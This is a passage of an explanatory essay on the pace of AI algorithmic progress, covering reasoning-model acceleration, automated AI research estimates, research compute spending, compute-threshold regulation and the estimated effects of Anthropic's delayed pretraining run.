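The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because developers began to use chains of thought, more RL and more inference compute within the same few months. Several steadily accelerating curves also predicted almost as well as the two lines, so we can't tell from the data whether the pace changed once or is still rising.

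The acceleration may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and developers have concentrated their RL. WeirdML shows no acceleration, which Epoch suggests is because developers haven't trained for its unusual limits on attempts and tools. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The study is evidence that new training methods can bring rapid progress in subjects where answers can be checked, but it provides much less evidence about other subjects.

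### A doubling time from past pretraining

The 2019–2025 pretraining experiment described earlier gives a much slower rate. Better corpora and better model recipes together raised compute efficiency by 1.57x a year. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, it doubles in (ln 2)/(ln g) years:

- with both levers, 0.693 / ln 1.57 = 1.54 years
- with better data alone, at 1.51x a year, 0.693 / ln 1.51 = 1.68 years

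Freezing the model recipe would therefore have added less than two months to each doubling. The difference looks even smaller when training compute is also growing. If compute grew fivefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.9x a year with improvements to both the model recipe and the data, and 7.6x with improvements to the data alone.

This only weakly supports the view that architecture can stay the same with little loss in capability. The runs were small, the recipes contained no large design changes, and developers can't keep improving models by filtering the same web archive better.

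The experiment also left out RL, and past progress hasn't been smooth. Epoch estimates that o1's reasoning training improved its results on science questions as much as about 9x the pretraining compute would have. At 1.57x a year, a gain of that size would take almost five years (ln 9 / ln 1.57 = 4.9). The two figures use different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that assuming a steady rate can badly underestimate the effect of a new training method.

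### When AI does the research

Automated research could raise the pace further, though it suits some kinds of improvement better than others. A researcher can test a new filter for web pages by training two small models on different selections and comparing their scores. AI agents can run hundreds of such comparisons at once. They can also write RL tasks, check that the tests run and discard tasks that no attempt solves, although the text-to-SQL experiment showed that an automatic reviewer can miss many errors. Improvements that appear only in very large models are harder to find this way because each test needs a lot of compute.

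AI companies already report that AI does much of their research work. According to Sullivan, Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 and took part in more than 90%. OpenAI says that before June its agents' total running time was less than its staff's working time, but that by mid-August the agents were running 3.1 days for every day its staff worked. Both figures measure how much AI is used, not how useful its work is. An agent that spends three days on a useless experiment raises OpenAI's ratio as much as one that spends three days finding a better training method.

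METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to estimate the effect on progress itself. After 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. By these estimates, the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

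The doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate runs from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other developers' models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's warnings that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central judgement.

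Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure in informal polls, saying the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if people do their own tasks 12 times as fast, the company still has to wait for training runs and the slowest parts of each project.

OpenAI's Pachocki gives automation less credit, attributing only a smaller part of the company's 2026 pretraining acceleration to it, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If so, automated research may speed up the arrival of new architectures as well as improve data and RL.

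### Where the research compute goes

An AI that proposes a hundred experiments still needs chips to run them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three developers divide their research spending:

| Developer | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
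| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Because experiments often leave chips idle, final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion would have paid for about 45,000 runs at $100,000 each, the amount Allen-Zhu spent on each of his largest models. A test at flagship scale can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so even OpenAI can afford only a few a year. Automated research should therefore speed up work on data and RL tasks first. But small experiments on data can also mislead, since strict filtering seems to help less in larger runs.

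### Progress when compute is fixed

Some forecasters expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI so quickly that capabilities rise sharply without more chips. Forethought asks what scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with compute, imply for this forecast.

Gundlach and colleagues project a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency from 2017 to 2025 if compute grows as it actually did, but only a 155-fold gain if compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over eight years, these gains amount to 14.4 and 7.3 doublings, so efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second.

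Even the 13-month figure depends on a change of architecture, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Forethought notes that the doubling time would be vastly longer if both compute and architecture were fixed. But these figures are for text prediction rather than reasoning.

Nobody has measured the effect of scale on RL's benefit in the same way. Forethought thinks the benefit probably also grows with scale. If so, developers would have gained far less from RL with 2019 compute budgets.

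Progress at fixed compute might therefore be slower than past trends suggest, though Forethought also gives an argument that it could be faster. If new improvements become worthwhile at each level of compute, automated researchers with a very large, fixed amount of compute might have many left to find, and past discoveries would be a poor guide to how many. For example, AI might find methods at 10³² FLOP that bring no benefit at 10²⁷.

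Larger budgets also make good ideas easier to recognise. At small scale, a badly implemented transformer might look no better than a well-tuned LSTM. Forethought suggests that at today's scale, even an awful implementation might be 100 times as efficient as the LSTM instead of 1,000 times, so its advantage would still be obvious. Whether an intelligence explosion could happen at fixed compute depends mainly on how many such ideas today's budgets have already made visible, and there's no good estimate of that number.

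### What rules based on training compute miss

How well limits on training runs work depends on the same question. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years, a run at the cap would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, the figure would be only 2.5 × 10²⁵. Progress that depends on scale therefore makes a strict cap more effective and a ban on algorithm research less necessary. Letting compute grow while trying to hold back algorithms would work less well, because researchers would keep finding new improvements through larger runs.

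A threshold on training compute can miss gains that come from other sources. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that laws in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assume that larger pretraining runs produce more advanced AI. Reasoning at inference time weakens that assumption. If two companies use the same trained model, the one that has it generate longer answers can solve harder problems without using more training compute.

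The EU AI Act covers part of this gap. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That total includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as pretraining, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to RL. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

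If Cursor's own training really made up about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, it used almost six times as much as the original model, far above the one-third limit. But a modification that uses little compute can also matter a great deal. Epoch estimates that o1's reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute already used. Another company could have made the same change to GPT-4o and stayed below the limit.

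Pachocki proposes a different kind of limit, in which developers agree not to train models below a certain log-perplexity until they can monitor AI behaviour better. This would catch efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. But he acknowledges that chains of thought greatly improve a model's abilities without lowering its log-perplexity.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit but think post-training alone might turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the limit ended, a company could apply several years of discoveries at once and quickly catch up with the earlier trend.

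### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which he considers slightly too low.

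The group has also estimated the effect of other restrictions:

| Restriction | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps to build others | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months | Lifland |
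| Capabilities research limited to 15% of compute | Intelligence explosion: about a year | Larsen and Dean |

The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that auditors verify how companies use their chips. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes the longer wait for legislation.

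In the model, a six-week delay sets progress back by only about 5–7% of that time, because capabilities research continues in the meantime. This is plausible because little of the research budget goes to final runs. Staff can keep improving data, RL tasks and existing models, and the later run can use what they learn.

The estimate doesn't show that pretraining matters little, because cancelling every new base model for years might have a much larger effect than starting one six weeks late. The estimate also comes from a forecasting model, and nobody can yet compare the forecast with what happened. It doesn't measure whether the extra time made Anthropic's systems safer.

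Other forecasts don't provide independent confirmation either. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) also found that waiting periods have modest effects, with a 14-day wait delaying superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the same group's forecasting model. In their runs, research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

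Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when pretraining was originally due to start and will know when it does. But the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, so its customers had a new flagship while the next base model was delayed.
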